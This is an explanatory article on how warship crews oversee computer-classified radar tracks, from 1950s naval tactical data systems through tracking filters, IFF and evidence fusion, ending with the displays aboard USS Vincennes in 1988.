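# Human oversight of automated target classification when operators see only machine-generated symbols

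## What operators see and what they have to decide

In human oversight of automated target classification, a computer works out what an object is and whose side it is on, and a person then approves an attack on it or has the chance to stop one. Navies began to work this way around 1960, when ships first carried computers to sort radar contacts, and armies now use software that marks vehicles and buildings in images. The person usually doesn't see the object itself and has to decide from a mark on a screen and whatever other information they can get in the time available.

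An operator at a console in a warship's *combat information center*, the room where the crew displays sensor data and controls the weapons, might see the upper half of a small diamond on the screen. The symbol means only "hostile aircraft". *Building the U.S. Navy's First Seagoing Digital System*, a history by Boslaugh, a retired captain who worked on the project, describes the code that the US Navy chose in the 1950s. A circle stands for a friendly object, a square for an unidentified one and a diamond for a hostile one. The upper half of the shape stands for an aircraft, the lower half for a submarine and the whole shape for a ship.

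A mark of this kind is a *symbol*. The display draws it for a track, and its shape or colour shows the track's assigned identity and category. A *track* is the computer's running estimate of one object's position, course and speed, and crews and computers refer to it by its *track number*. Tracks are based on *raw sensor data*, the signal or image as the sensor delivers it, before a computer interprets it. On a radar screen, these data are called *raw video* and appear as blips of light, some from aircraft and others from rain or waves.

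Before firing, the operator needs to know who the object belongs to, how large it is, what type it is and what it is about to do. The symbol helps more with some of these questions than with others.

The half diamond directly shows the object's *identity*, the side it is taken to be on. Possible values include friend, neutral, unknown, assumed hostile and hostile. Part of the evidence comes from *IFF* (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a suitably equipped aircraft answers with a code. The symbol doesn't show the evidence behind the identity, so a half diamond based on strong evidence looks the same as one based on a guess somebody entered ten minutes ago.

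The symbol does not show the size of an aircraft or a group. The half diamond is the same size for a light aircraft and an airliner, and several aircraft flying close together can appear as one blip and so become one track. The Navy's engineers planned a separate console to deal with such groups. According to Boslaugh, an operator there could greatly enlarge a blip to see whether it was a group, and could sometimes count the aircraft in it.

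*Classification* is the computer's or the operator's judgement of an object's type, such as airliner, fighter or missile. "Aircraft" is a much coarser category and leaves out most of what matters for the decision.

*Intent* is what the object is about to do. No sensor measures it, so people infer it from behaviour and context, such as course, altitude, radio silence or shooting nearby an hour earlier. An aircraft flying straight at a ship may be attacking it, or the ship may lie under an air route.

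An operator can raise a *false alarm* by calling a harmless object hostile, or make a *miss* by calling a hostile object harmless. When the computer classifies the object first, the operator's errors also depend on *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. The usual proposed remedy is an *independent check*, a test of the machine's conclusion that uses evidence the machine did not use or that can fail separately. Reading the same symbol on a second screen does not qualify. Operators can instead call the aircraft by radio or look at it through binoculars, though either method can fail for its own reasons.

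### Why computers came to draw the picture

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *CIC Combat Information Center Yesterday and Today* traces the combat information center to "radar plot", a shipboard space for keeping track of planes and ships that at first had no plotting tables. By the early 1950s it had grown into a large team. Boslaugh's *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO* describes how sailors picked blips off a radar scope, worked out course and speed by hand from successive positions, and wrote the results in grease pencil on a sheet of edge-lit plexiglass. They wrote in mirror image so that the officers on the other side could read it. Next to each line they wrote a track number, an altitude if they had one, and whether the target was friendly, hostile or unknown. Every ship covered one wedge of the sky and read its plots to the others by voice radio.

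Hand plotting could not keep up with jet aircraft. In exercises in 1948, the Royal Navy found that its teams could properly plot about 12 simultaneous raids and assign fighters or guns to them. Above 20, the organisation broke down, regardless of how many plotters there were or how experienced they were. The US Navy ran similar exercises in 1950 and compared the attack plans with what the ships had recorded. A quarter of the attackers never appeared on any ship's plot. Officers assigned guns or fighters to only about three quarters of the rest, so close to half of all the attackers would have got through even if every assigned weapon had scored a kill. Boslaugh also quotes an Australian account of hand plotting, from as late as 1970, in which experienced operators called out about 12 contacts a minute. At that rate, an operator with 20 aircraft to report would return to each one every 100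 seconds, in which time an aircraft at 500 knots covers about 14 nautical miles.

The symbol solved a real problem, and criticism of what it hides should acknowledge that. The older picture also showed conclusions that someone else had drawn. The officer behind the plexiglass read a sailor's handwriting, while the echo itself appeared on another man's scope.

The first working solution was the Royal Navy's Comprehensive Display System, an analogue machine that went to sea in the carrier HMS *Victorious* in 1958. An operator steered a cursor over a blip with a joystick and pressed a button. The machine then stored the blip's position, track number and altitude, a code for the size of the group, and a digit for friendly, hostile or unidentified. The prototype displayed this information as symbols, but the production version showed the original blip with small numbers around it, so the officer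 who had to decide could still see the echo. The system worked well. When 23 American jet bombers made a mock attack on *Victorious*, the US Navy itself counted 21 as intercepted.

The US Air Force built SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a continental air-defence network whose computers filled whole buildings. Its display tubes contained a thin stencil that produced crisp symbols. The Navy would have used these tubes, but the stencil could not survive the shock and vibration of a ship. A 1954 study of how to extend SAGE to the sea led Commander Irvin McNally, a radar specialist, to write the concept for the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS). The Navy had NTDS aboard its first test ships in 1961.

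Boslaugh reports in *McNally's Challenge, Conceptualizing the Naval Tactical Data System* that McNally asked to keep the raw radar picture and lay computed symbols over it. The later design goals also called for the symbols to appear with the raw video without obscuring it. Operators needed the radar blips in any case, because the early system did not detect aircraft by itself. A sailor repeatedly used a track ball to place a small circle over each blip, and the computer estimated course and speed from the series of positions. A position slightly off the expected line could mean that the aircraft had begun to turn or that the sailor had misplaced the circle, and the programmers found it hard to make a computer tell the difference.

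The division of labour in NTDS matters more for oversight than the symbols do. Boslaugh lists seven console types, four for entering information (detection and tracking, identification, height, and size) and three for using it (command, fighter control, and threat evaluation with weapons assignment). One person settled a track's identity, and someone else at a different console acted on it.

The other is the *data link*, a radio network over which units share tracks and identities. NTDS ships exchanged tracks automatically. When several ships could see an object, the computers sent only the best track, judged mainly by how regularly the radar positions had come in. The link carried the computed track. A complete record of one air target took about 90 bits, far too few to hold any picture of an echo. A ship that received the track could display an ordinary symbol for an aircraft its own radar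 had never detected. Link 16, a later network of the same kind, was coming into use by the mid-1990s in all the American services, NATO and five other nations, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Comment and Discussion* (1995).

In the late 1950s American engineers designed Typhon, a missile system whose radar was to feed a digital computer directly. *Legacy of NTDS*, a chapter on the Engineering and Technology History Wiki, records that its scopes would have shown no live video, only computer-generated signals. The radar performed badly, and the Secretary of Defense cancelled the programme in January 1964. The project he ordered in its place became Aegis, which took over the computers and operator displays of the NTDS line. The cruiser USS *Vincennes* carried Aegis when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The plan for Typhon does not establish what the Aegis screens showed, but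 some engineers in the late 1950s already thought an air-defence crew could do without raw video, only a few years after others had required it.

### Three ways of not having the data

People often say that an operator "saw only the symbol". The phrase covers three situations, and they call for different remedies.

The data may be *out of reach*, meaning that the operator cannot call them up because the system never kept them or because they exist only aboard another ship. A track that arrives over a data link is the standard case, and Typhon's scopes would have been another. Telling the operator to be more careful is pointless in these cases. Either somebody changes the equipment, or the rules for firing have to allow for an operator who cannot check.

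The data may be *a step away*, so the operator has to check another display, press a button or ask a colleague. NTDS showed course, speed and altitude on a small separate read-out beside the console, and only for the track that the operator had selected. The enlarged blip that might show four aircraft instead of one was on the size console, where someone else sat. A manual or procurement contract could correctly describe these data as available, but whether an operator fetches them depends on time, workload and whether anything about the symbol prompts doubt.

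Operators may also have the data in view but not read it. When the display shows raw video under the symbols, the blip appears a few millimetres from the diamond, but an operator who has learned to trust diamonds may stop looking at blips. Supplying more data does not help and could make the problem worse by crowding the screen. Training might help, as might a display that draws attention to conflicts between the data and the symbol.

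An inquiry that finds "the information was available to the crew" has ruled out only the first of these. It has not settled whether the crew had to take a further step to see the information or already had it in plain sight, and both the blame and the repair depend on which it was.

Whether data is in view, a step away or out of reach also depends on who needs it and how much time they have. If a request for data takes 30 seconds to answer, the data is a step away for an operator with five minutes but out of reach for one with 20 seconds. The sailor with the track ball has the echo in view, while the officer who gives the order may have it a step away, and the captain of another ship in the same force may not be able to get it at all. Asking whether a system gives access to its data therefore makes little sense without specifying to whom and how fast.

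A blip in the raw data can confirm that something is there, roughly where it is, and sometimes how many aircraft there are, but it does not show whose they are. Even an operator with perfect access to the raw video could have no independent way to check the label "hostile", which came from another source.

### Approving an attack and stopping one

In 1962, some of the officers about to take command of new missile ships came to the NTDS project office to say that no computer was going to fire their nuclear-tipped missiles. Boslaugh recalls that the office told them the system was an aid to their judgement and would never fire on its own. McNally's design left the firing key to a person. The computer calculated how close each track would pass and when. It combined this with factors such as speed, altitude and raid size to rank the tracks by threat, and it recommended a weapon. The ship's weapons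 coordinator could ask for alternatives before choosing.

Under control by approval, which policy documents often call having a human "in the loop", a person must approve each attack before the system carries it out. Under control by veto, or having a human "on the loop", the system carries out the attack unless someone interrupts it once it is under way.

Approval and veto differ most when the operator is slow, distracted or unsure. If the system needs approval to fire, it holds fire while the operator hesitates, which keeps a harmless aircraft safe but may let a real missile through. If the system fires unless the operator vetoes the attack, it can shoot down a harmless aircraft that the computer mistook for a threat, without anyone having agreed to it. Veto is therefore most tempting against weapons that arrive within seconds, because the ship could be lost while the system waits for a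 person, but these weapons also give the operator the least time to find a reason to object.

An officer can formally approve an attack without being able to check the evidence for it. The NTDS ranking included unidentified tracks as well as confirmed hostile ones and was based largely on geometry, so an unidentified airliner on course to pass over the ship could move up the list without anyone having judged its intent. An officer who accepts the top entry and turns the key without access to the evidence behind it adds a decision to fire but no new information about the target. Someone with a veto and a view of the raw data might catch an error that this officer could not, if there were enough time to look.

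## How a radar echo becomes a symbol with an identity

To learn what a half diamond is based on, an officer has to trace it back through a chain of computations. A radar sends out pulses and receives echoes. Equipment picks out the stronger echoes, groups them into single reports, links the reports from one turn of the antenna to the next, and estimates a course and speed. Other sensors add their reports. A person or a program then assigns an identity, and the display draws the symbol. Each step discards information, usually for a good reason, and later steps can rarely recover it.

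AN/SYS-1 is a useful example because its engineers published how it worked. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University developed it in the 1970s to automate the existing search radars of American destroyers. *Terrier/Tartar* (Bath, 1981) describes the design, and *Search Radar Automation* (Emch and Kirkland, 1992) recounts its history. Both articles appeared in the laboratory's own journal, so they are better evidence of how the system worked than of its performance.

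### From echo to plot

A search radar's antenna typically turns once every eight to ten seconds, sweeping the beam around with it. By Bath's count, such a radar has about a million chances a second to detect something, one for each *resolution cell*. A resolution cell is a volume as wide as the beam and as deep as the pulse, within which the radar cannot separate two objects. An antenna that turns once in eight seconds therefore covers about eight million cells per turn. Nearly all of them contain only receiver noise or *clutter*, the unwanted echoes from land, sea and weather.

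The equipment keeps a cell only if its echo exceeds a threshold. Emch and Kirkland describe an early attempt to automate radar tracking for NTDS with a fixed threshold, which let through so much clutter that false targets overloaded the computer. The SYS-1 electronics instead compared each cell with a few cells just before and behind it, so the threshold rose inside a rainstorm and fell again in clear air.

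In the textbook version of this method, the equipment averages the power in *N* neighbouring cells and multiplies the average by a factor *k*. If the noise power follows an exponential distribution and the designer accepts a probability *P* of a false detection in each cell, then

$$k = N\left(P^{-1/N} - 1\right)$$

With 16 neighbours and one false detection per million cells, *k* is about 22. The radar would still produce about one false detection every second.

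This method is known to miss aircraft that are close to one with a stronger echo. If one of the 16 neighbouring cells contains another aircraft, with an echo 100 times as strong as the noise, the average rises to about 7 times the noise and the threshold to about 158 times. An aircraft whose echo is 50 times the noise would be detected if it flew alone, but here it falls below the threshold until the two move apart. Filtering by Doppler shift, the change in frequency that a moving object gives its echo, can also hide aircraft. It removes most clutter, which hardly moves, but it can also remove an aircraft that flies across the line of sight, because its distance from the radar hardly changes.

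A radar with a 1.5-degree beam, an eight-second rotation and 300 pulses a second strikes an aircraft with about ten pulses each time the beam passes over it. The computer groups the resulting neighbouring detections into a *plot*, a single report with a time, a range, a bearing and sometimes a height. It usually takes the centre of the group as the position, which is far more precise than the beam's width would suggest. Grouping can merge two aircraft that are close together into one plot, or split a strong echo that spills over several cells into two.

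SYS-1 also used the strength and angular width of each detection to distinguish aircraft from clutter. A very strong echo was a good sign of a real target against sea clutter, but near land the background level was a more useful indicator. If too many new tracks began to form in one area, the program tightened its criteria there until the number dropped. This kept the picture usable but made it harder for a faint real aircraft to appear on the screen in the most cluttered areas.

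Designers of systems that work on images also divide the task into stages. *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* (Dudgeon and Lacoss, 1993) describes a first stage that needs little computation and is meant to eliminate most of the sensor data without losing the targets. Any target it wrongly eliminates never reaches the more careful stages or the human operator.

### Would the blip have shown the size of the aircraft?

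After a mistaken shootdown, people often ask why nobody noticed that the object was as big as an airliner, assuming that the raw video showed its size. Two short formulas show when it would.

A radar can separate two objects in range only if their echoes do not overlap. For a simple pulse of length *τ*, with *c* the speed of light, the smallest separation is

$$\Delta R = \frac{c\,\tau}{2}$$

The division by two reflects the journey out and back. Across the line of sight, the resolution is roughly the width of the beam, which is the range *R* multiplied by the beamwidth *θ* in radians:

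$$W = R\,\theta$$

A radar with a 1-microsecond pulse and a 1.5-degree beam (illustrative values, not those of any particular ship) resolves 150 metres in range. At 37 kilometres, or 20 nautical miles, its beam is about 970 metres wide. An Airbus A300 is about 54 metres long and an F-14 fighter about 19, so each fits inside a single cell of 150 by 970 metres and appears on the screen as one spot the size of that cell. The airliner would have to come within about 2 kilometres before its length matched the width of the beam.

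Photographs of real screens match the arithmetic. On the display that Emch and Kirkland reproduce, aircraft are one or two small dots, while rain and land form large bright masses. In July 1988, after the *Vincennes* had shot down an Airbus, Time's *Terrible Tragedy* quoted Admiral Crowe as saying it was "difficult" to identify an aircraft's type "from a radar blip". Crowe was defending his own service, but the experts cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655* agreed with him, and for an ordinary search radar the geometry supports this view.

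A blip can hint at a target's size only through its width. A stronger echo stays above the threshold for longer as the beam sweeps past, so it paints a wider arc. If the beam has the usual bell-shaped profile, an echo that peaks at 10 times the threshold covers about 1.9 degrees, and one that peaks at 100 times covers about 2.7. An experienced operator could have noticed that 40% difference. But the same fighter would produce it by closing from 37 to 21 kilometres, since echo strength falls with the fourth power of range.

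Raw video is better at showing how many aircraft there are. With the same pulse, two aircraft flying 300 metres apart, one behind the other, give two separate blips on an enlarged display. If they were flying side by side at a range of 37 kilometres, they would need to be nearly a kilometre apart to appear separately. The operator at the NTDS size console, who enlarged blips to look for groups, could therefore find them at least some of the time. Judging the length of a single aircraft from the same blip would have been close to guesswork.

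### What a finer measurement can reveal

The strength of an echo depends on the aircraft's *radar cross-section*, a measure of how much energy it reflects back. A computer can correct for range, so it can estimate this quantity better than someone watching a blip. But an aircraft's cross-section varies greatly with the angle from which the radar illuminates it, and over the sea, a reflection off the surface can cancel the direct echo for a while. Averaging over many measurements helps, but large aircraft still resemble one another. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes a program that classifies aircraft by motion and cross-section. The program confused bombers with airliners because their values were too close.

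Jet engines offer a more distinctive sign. The blades of the fan and compressor chop the echo as they turn, which adds frequencies to it. The spacing of these frequencies depends on the number of blades and the speed of rotation, so a radar can sometimes recognise the type of engine. To do this, it needs many pulses and a view into the engine, usually from ahead. A fan with 30 blades that turns 60 times a second sends 1,800 blades past a given point each second. A search radar that transmits 300 pulses a second samples far too slowly to measure that.

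A *high-resolution range profile* does measure length. The radar transmits a signal that covers a wide band of frequencies, and its range resolution becomes

$$\Delta R = \frac{c}{2B}$$

where *B* is the bandwidth. With 150 megahertz, it resolves 1 metre. An airliner seen from the front now spreads over some 50 cells and a fighter over about 20, with peaks from the nose, engines, wings and tail. The pattern changes with the viewing angle, so the program has to compare it with a library of profiles from many angles, and an aircraft missing from the library may come out as the nearest thing in it.

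Both techniques require the radar to spend extra time on one object. If a ship's radar lacks the necessary modes, the crew cannot recover the information from stored blips. A radar in a particular mode may be able to distinguish two objects even when the search radar that produced the track could not.

Receivers that listen for an aircraft's own radar provide a different kind of evidence. In 1988, experts in the Los Angeles Times' *Focus on Aegis Electronic System* asked why the ship had not distinguished a civilian radar's transmissions from the more powerful ones of a fighter's. Reports from these receivers can also be wrong. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* tests methods for combining such reports by simulating a receiver that names the wrong emitter 3 times in 10 and a database of 135 possible targets. These receivers also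 can't identify an aircraft that keeps its radar switched off.

### From plots to a track

A plot is a position at one moment. To form a track, the computer must decide which plots came from the same aircraft. It predicts where each track should be on the radar's next rotation and searches for a plot within a window, called a *gate*, around that point. At 250 metres per second, an aircraft covers 2 kilometres during an eight-second rotation, so the gate cannot be very small.

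When two aircraft cross, both plots may fall inside both gates, and the computer may swap them. If it does, the identity stays with the track number, so a "friend" label that belonged to one aircraft is now attached to the other. A program that examined every possible grouping of plots would make fewer such mistakes. Bath explains that this needed far more computing power than a ship had, so SYS-1 assigned plots to tracks step by step as the detections came in.

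Once a plot belongs to a track, the computer has to combine the measured position with the predicted one. The simplest common method is the *alpha-beta filter*. Along one axis, with *T* seconds between looks, it first predicts the new position from the last estimates of position *x* and speed *v*:

$$x_{\text{pred}} = x_{\text{old}} + T\,v_{\text{old}}$$

It then takes the difference *r* between the measured position *z* and the prediction, and corrects both estimates by a fraction of it:

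$$r = z - x_{\text{pred}}, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{pred}} + \alpha\,r, \qquad v_{\text{new}} = v_{\text{old}} + \frac{\beta}{T}\,r$$

Suppose *T* is 8 seconds, α is 0.5, β is 0.2 and the estimated speed is 200 metres per second. The filter predicts that the aircraft will have moved 1,600 metres. The plot appears at 1,760 metres, so *r* is 160 metres. The filter adds half of *r* to the predicted position, giving 1,680 metres, and raises the estimated speed only slightly, to 204 metres per second.

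The filter corrects the track by only part of *r* because most of *r* may be measurement error, but this also makes the track lag behind a real change. If the aircraft slows by 1 metre per second every second, the speed estimate settles at 16 metres per second (about 30 knots) too high. Larger values of α and β make the track follow manoeuvres faster but let more noise through. A Kalman filter, which SYS-1 approximated, adjusts the weights as it runs, but no filter can distinguish a turn from a bad measurement using only the first unexpected plot.

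Height is especially sensitive to small errors in angle. An error of 0.2 degrees in the radar's vertical angle shifts the measured height of an aircraft at 37 kilometres by about 130 metres. If two successive heights both carry errors of that size, the rate of climb calculated from them alone is uncertain by about 23 metres per second, or 4,500 feet per minute, so an airliner in an ordinary climb could appear to be diving. Smoothing over many measurements reduces the error, but the operator has to wait longer for a reliable rate.

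The computer also has to decide whether the track is real. According to Bath, this usually requires three or four detections that form a plausible path. With one radar, that takes about 16 to 30 seconds from the first detection. SYS-1 graded its tracks as tentative, assumed or firm and normally passed on only the firm ones, but Emch and Kirkland note that it could report a tentative track immediately for low-flying missiles. The designers accepted more false tracks in order to report these missiles sooner.

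Despite these errors, automatic tracking was an improvement over manual tracking. In the 1960s, a team from the laboratory recorded a ship's raw radar video in the Gulf of Tonkin, together with the tracks its operators were entering. Played back slowly, the video showed many well-defined tracks, but the operators' tracks matched them very poorly. Crossing tracks and fading echoes had confused the operators, who also missed many aircraft near clutter. An early automatic system, run on the same recordings, found and held most of them. The laboratory had an interest in that result, but the Navy's test organisation reached a similar one in 1978, when it ran more than 300 aircraft sorties against SYS-1 with the developers excluded and judged the system significantly better than manual tracking. Someone who checks a track against the raw video has more information than the symbol provides, but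 won't necessarily be better than the automatic system at judging which dots belong together.

### One track from several sensors

A warship usually has several radars, and each has its own errors. If the north alignments of two radars differ by half a degree, they place the same aircraft about 320 metres apart at a range of 37 kilometres and 1.3 kilometres apart at 150 kilometres. With a narrow gate, the computer may show one aircraft as two tracks, but widening the gate may make it merge two aircraft into one.

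IFF replies raise the same problem, because the IFF equipment measures a reply's range and bearing separately from the radar echo, and the computer or an operator has to attach the reply to a track. A genuine reply can be attached to the wrong aircraft's track. This matters for the military reply of 1988, which most likely came from an F-14, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.

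*Direct Perception Displays for Military Radar-Based Air Surveillance* (Witt, Grandt and Küttelwesch, 2009) reports that the computer on German Type 124 frigates fuses data from the ship's own sensors and from other units on the data link before it identifies and classifies contacts. The identity is therefore based on the merged track, and a fault in one contributor affects the result for all of them. Witt and colleagues add that operators would have liked to know how complete, accurate and current the data were, but the ship's long-range radar did not provide this information.

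A sector without symbols could mean that no aircraft were there or that the radar was not searching it. One officer on these frigates set which sectors the radar covered, while another judged the threats. The displays then in use did not show the coverage, so the second officer had to hear about it and remember it.

### What an IFF reply proves

An IFF interrogator queries an aircraft's transponder in one of several modes. In the older modes, the transponder identifies the mode from the spacing between two pulses.

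| Mode | Users | Reply | What the reply supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Military | Two-digit code, often for a mission | Weak evidence of a military aircraft |
| 2 | Military | Four-digit code for a unit or aircraft | Weak evidence of a particular military aircraft |
| 3/A | Civil and military | Four-digit code from air traffic control | A match with a known flight |
| C | Civil and military | Pressure altitude in steps of 100 feet | Height, independent of the radar |
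| S | Civil and military | Unique address of the aircraft | A match with a registered aircraft |
| 4 | Military | Encrypted response | Strong evidence of a friend |
| 5 | Military | Encrypted response, newer than Mode 4, with more data | Strong evidence of a friend |

The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* describes Mode 3 as the civilian equivalent of military IFF. Its codes have four digits, each from 0 to 7, which gives 4,096 combinations, and a hostile pilot can set any of them. The encrypted modes are much harder to imitate because a correct reply requires the current key.

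A missing IFF reply is much weaker evidence than a reply. The Los Angeles Times' *Beyond Visual Range* explains that IFF can at best confirm that an aircraft is friendly, never that it is neutral or hostile, although crews take silence as a sign of a "non-friendly" aircraft. Every airliner is non-friendly in this sense when interrogated in an encrypted mode, because it has no key and stays silent, as an enemy would.

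That silence is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. If 10 of 1,000 aircraft are hostile, 90 are friendly and 900 are neutral, and 5% of the friendly ones fail to answer, the silent group contains all 10 hostile aircraft, 4 or 5 friendly ones and all 900 neutral ones. The hostile share rises only from 1.0% of all the aircraft to 1.1% of those that did not answer. The test removes almost all the friendly aircraft but does not separate hostile aircraft from neutral ones such as airliners.

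Silence in Mode 3 is somewhat more informative, because an airliner should reply in that mode. But the transponder may be off or broken, the aircraft's body may block the signal, or the interrogator may have been pointed in the wrong direction. A crew that knows how often these things happen locally can judge how much weight to give the silence. Without that knowledge, a missing reply is a reason to look for other evidence.

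### Rules that assign an identity

Many systems use if-then rules to turn such evidence into an identity. On the German frigates, the criteria cover speed, altitude, course, IFF replies and radar emissions, and the crew knows in advance which friendly and civil codes to expect. Witt and colleagues mention very high speed and sudden changes of speed or height as signs of a military aircraft. For every track, operators had to make many of these comparisons themselves from columns of numbers and combine the results in their heads.

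A simplified set of rules might first label a track as a friend if it gives an encrypted reply. The rules would label a remaining track neutral if it sends an expected civil code and keeps to an air route. A track that does neither would become assumed hostile if it flies very fast or emits hostile radar signals. Everything else would stay unknown.

The main advantage of such rules is that people can read them, so after an error an investigator can find the rule that produced the label and argue about whether it was sensible. Their weakness is that they have sharp cutoffs. If the route is 10 nautical miles wide, an airliner 5.1 miles from the centre line fails the test just as one 50 miles away does. The rules also treat a code the aircraft never sent the same as one the ship failed to receive, unless somebody has written a separate branch for receiver faults.

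Rules can also cover intent. Bhutia and colleagues compute whether an aircraft is getting closer and whether it points towards the observer's aircraft, and they add a condition for approaches from behind. A program combines these results with the aircraft's probable type and labels it hostile, suspicious or non-hostile. An airliner on a route overhead meets the first two conditions, so only its probable type can keep the program from labelling it hostile.

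The program was 93% accurate, but the aircraft were simulated. In the generated data, a stretch of flight counted as attacking if the aircraft pointed at the observer and closed in. The program had to recover labels that came largely from that geometry. No pilot's purpose was behind these flights, so the 93% does not measure how often the method would infer one correctly.

### How computers combine uncertain evidence

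The alternative to rules is to give each piece of evidence a weight. In the Bayesian method, the computer starts with the odds that an aircraft is hostile before it considers the new evidence. It multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more often such evidence appears with hostile aircraft than with harmless ones:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{hostile})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{harmless})}$$

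The reliability of a hostile label depends more than most people expect on how many tracks are hostile to begin with. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, and that a system labels 95% of hostile tracks and 5% of harmless ones as hostile. On average, it will label 9.5 hostile tracks and 49.5 harmless ones as hostile. Only about 16% of those 59 tracks are hostile, so an operator who trusts the label because the system is "95% accurate" will be wrong about five times out of six.

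In the same setting, the system is very reliable when it passes a track as harmless. Of the 941 tracks it passes, an average of 0.5 are hostile. In a war where 300 of the 1,000 tracks were hostile, the same equipment with the same settings would be right about 89% of the time when it labeled a track "hostile". An engineer therefore can't state the label's reliability without knowing what share of the tracks are hostile.

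*Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2018) gives the example of a sensor that reports Russian bombers with 80% confidence, once over Kiev and once over New York. If the 80% assumes even prior odds, the likelihood ratio is 4. If only one candidate in a thousand is such a bomber, the same report implies a probability of just 0.4%. Operators often make this correction themselves when they ask whether a report makes sense in its setting. But context can also mislead them, and a crew that has just been in a fight may start from prior odds that are far too high.

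More evidence helps if it is independent. In the example with 10 hostile tracks, the likelihood ratio of the label is 95 divided by 5, or 19. If a second test of equal quality also labels the track hostile, and its errors are unrelated to the first test's, the odds are multiplied by 19 again and the probability rises from 16% to 78%. If the second test processes the same radar data and repeats the first one's mistakes, the probability stays at 16%. A computer that treats the two results as independent will still report 78%, and an operator cannot tell from that figure that it is wrong.

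A Bayesian program has to divide all the weight among individual possibilities, but a program that uses Dempster-Shafer theory can also assign weight to a set, such as "bomber or airliner", when the evidence cannot distinguish between its members. *Belief* in a possibility counts only the evidence that points specifically to it, while *plausibility* counts all the evidence compatible with it. The gap between the two shows how much remains undecided.

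A worked example in *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015) shows how wide that gap can be. For one aircraft, the belief in "friend" is 0.16 and its plausibility 0.73, while for "neutral" they are 0.14 and 0.64. The specific evidence hardly favours either. If the program divides every shared amount equally among the members of its set, "friend" comes to about 0.40. A display that must show one identity might well show "friend" on that basis.

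To combine two sources, the program uses Dempster's rule. It multiplies the amounts *m* that the sources assign to compatible sets, discards the contradictory combinations and scales up what is left:

$$m(A) = \frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{B \cap C = A} m_1(B)\,m_2(C), \qquad K = \sum_{B \cap C = \emptyset} m_1(B)\,m_2(C)$$

Here *K* measures the conflict between the sources. When it is large, the scaling can produce absurd results. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed this with a medical example, adapted here to aircraft. One sensor gives 0.99 to "airliner" and 0.01 to "helicopter". Another gives 0.99 to "fighter" and 0.01 to "helicopter". Only "helicopter" gets any weight from both sensors, so Dempster's rule makes it certain, even though each sensor gave it only 0.01.

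Yager's more cautious rule assigns the conflicting belief to "could be anything", which preserves the uncertainty but gives the pilot or officer little to act on. As a compromise, Bhutia and colleagues define in advance which types resemble each other and move belief to that group when the evidence is close. If a classifier gives 0.40 to "bomber" and 0.35 to "airliner", their method transfers 0.70 to "bomber or airliner" and leaves very little on either alone. When outputs were combined across three classifiers and over time, the method scored 88%, against 85% for Dempster's rule with the same classifiers.

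The score needs careful interpretation. For whole flights, "bomber or airliner" counted as correct for either aircraft, so the program could have scored well without ever telling the two apart. The simulated bombers and airliners also all flew at 75 to 105 metres per second, at most about 200 knots, far below an airliner's normal cruising speed. The program received 1,000 measurements in 20 seconds, whereas a search radar that turns once every eight seconds would have delivered two or three.

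A classification that indicates its own limits is still valuable to someone who may have to fire. *A Target Classification Decision Aid* (2013) calls for something similar in naval work, where the operator reports a general category, a type, a class or a single vessel, depending on the quality of the information. *Object Recognition and Identification Using ESM Data* (2016) cites STANAG 4162, NATO's standard for combining identification data. None of this helps an operator whose display has no symbol for an ambiguous result such as "bomber or airliner".

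### What remains in the symbol

Consoles in the US Navy's AN/UYA-4 family received raw video and computer data separately. According to *Data Display Group AN/UYA-4(V)*, a switchboard carried the video from the sensors, while the console generated its symbols from digital messages sent by the computer. For the related AN/UYQ-21 family, *The AN-UYQ-21(V) symbol set* explains that the computer used data entered by the operator to determine which symbol to show and where. The console briefly took the electron beam away from the radar sweep to draw the symbol, and it drew the symbol just as clearly when the entry was wrong.

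By this stage, a track with a 16% chance of being hostile and one with an 89% chance can have the same half diamond. The probability would take only seven bits as a whole-number percentage. Choosing that number is harder because it depends on the odds assumed before the evidence came in, and the ship that computes it and the ship that receives it may have good reasons to assume different odds.

The symbol also doesn't show the source of the identity. An encrypted reply, a rule about air routes and another ship's report can all produce the same "friend" symbol.

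Operators can easily overlook the age of the evidence behind a symbol's identity because the symbol keeps moving. Each new plot updates the position, but the identity may stay the same until someone changes it or a rule runs again. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 90 kilometres in six minutes. Its symbol can show a position that is a few seconds old with an identity that is six minutes old, and its track may have crossed another in that time.

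## What the Vincennes displays showed and left out in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an aircraft climbing out of Bandar Abbas, Iran, for an F-14 fighter. It was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled trip to Dubai. The crew shot it down about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) combines his report with comments by General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Navy was investigating itself, so its opinions deserve some caution, but the recordings behind them are very good. The ship's computers recorded every track's position, altitude and IFF replies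 second by second, along with the buttons operators pressed at many consoles. Analysts could therefore compare crew members' memories with the information available on their screens. They could not recover the same data for the captain and his two main advisers, so nobody can establish which tracks those three selected.

Throughout the flight, *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. One of the ship's two guns jammed at 06:50 Greenwich time, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots so the other could fire at the boats, which threw books and loose equipment off the consoles. Captain Will Rogers kept his own display on the boats and relied on others for information about aircraft.

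### Where the crew got its information

The captain and his senior officers sat in front of four large screens, each 42 inches square. These showed the computer's picture, using the same family of symbols as NTDS, each with a line for course and speed. Operators could change the scale, draw coastlines and air routes, and attach a text tag of up to 24 characters to any track. The screens showed a map seen from above and could not show altitude in real time, so an airliner climbing towards the ship would have looked identical to a fighter diving at it on the same course and at the same speed.

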